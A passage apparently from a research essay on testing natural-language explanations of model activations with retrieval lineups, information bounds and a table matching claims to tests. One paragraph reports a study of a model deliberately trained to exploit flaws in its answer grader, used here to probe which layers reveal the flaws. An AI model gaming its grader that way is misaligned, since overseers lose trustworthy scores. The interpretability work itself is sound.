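A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation lacks information, because Fano's inequality gives only a minimum. If a reader scores at chance, that minimum is zero bits, but the explanation may contain information that the reader failed to use. For example, the judge that missed Sood's planted word was right 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

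An explanation can also fail because it is true but general. "The model is checking whether the verb agrees with its subject" might be accurate and useful, but it would fit thousands of sentences. Shorter and more abstract explanations are more likely to fail this way. The tester can check for this by counting how many of the candidates the explanation truly describes. If it describes all of them, the failure is not evidence that the explanation is false.

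The information may also be in another activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Explanations from an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model often mentioned the flaws themselves. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits the model had learned, but not the flaws behind them. A poor result at one layer therefore doesn't show that an NLA would fail at another.

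Before concluding that an explanation is bad, a tester should check that a stronger reader also fails with it and that a reader given a good explanation of the same source succeeds. If both are true, the explanation probably lacks the details needed to pick the source out of the lineup, or gets them wrong.

### What the test is good for

Defenders of retrieval tests can reply that they never meant the tests to certify every claim in an explanation. The tests catch explanations that are generic or belong to another input, which are both serious problems. Someone reading descriptions one at a time might not notice that a verbalizer produces the same fluent paragraph for every activation, or that a programming error has paired each description with the next item in the dataset.

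A retrieval test detects both quickly. In lineups of ten, a mismatched explanation would produce five correct picks in a row only about once in 100,000 attempts, provided the lineups don't give the answer away. Sood used a small retrieval test for this purpose, to check whether a description could be matched to its own question among seven others.

The same reasoning shows why retrieval is poor at detecting false claims. A generic explanation would lead to a correct pick 10% of the time, while explanations from either of Lek and colleagues' NLAs for Gemma do so almost ten times as often. A correct pick is therefore strong evidence that an explanation isn't generic. But correct picks are equally likely with both NLAs, so they provide no evidence about whether an explanation came from the more accurate one.

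With better distractors, retrieval can test the truth of individual claims. Denamganaï points out that asking whether a claim is true amounts to choosing between the claim and its negation. If an explanation reliably helps readers choose "the owner is suing the repair firm" over "the owner is not suing the repair firm", it conveys that fact. But each lineup tests only the facts on which its candidates differ, so the rest of the explanation remains unchecked.

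Šekrst and Geld suggest using separate fields for the part of a description that identifies a state and the part that says what the state does. They would also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and treat it as a minimum for claims that can't be checked. That seems sensible for published NLA results, although nobody knows whether a verbalizer makes mistakes about the text about as often as it makes mistakes about the model's processing.

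### Claims and the tests they need

A retrieval test with random distractors and a shuffled-evidence floor is enough to support the first claim in this table. Each of the other claims needs a further test.

| Claim about the explanations | Further test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| They are neither generic nor mismatched | None | Readers clearly beat the floor |
| They carry a large amount of information about the source | Retrieval from a large pool, with the Fano bound | A high minimum number of bits |
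| The information is in the ordinary meaning of the words | An outside reader, with paraphrased explanations and distractors that share the source's vocabulary | The score stays about the same |
| They convey specific facts as well as the gist | Distractors that differ from the source in one fact | Readers beat the floor for each kind of fact that matters |
| Their claims are true of the input | A check of each claim against the source | Few claims are unsupported or contradicted |
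| They reflect the activation and not just a guess from the text | The same text given to differently trained models, with one verbalizer for all of them | The descriptions differ in the way the training predicts |
| They help someone who already has the input | Predictions from the input alone and from the input with the explanation | The explanation improves the predictions |
| The model uses the information as described | Edits to the claim, followed by steering | The model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts |
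| They reveal why the model gave an answer | A second run without the suspected cause | Readers can tell when the cause changed the answer, even without knowing the correct answer |
| A monitor can use them on new conversations | One fixed threshold for all conversations | Few missed cases and few false alarms |
| People can use them | The same lineups or predictions with human readers | People do well enough for the intended use |
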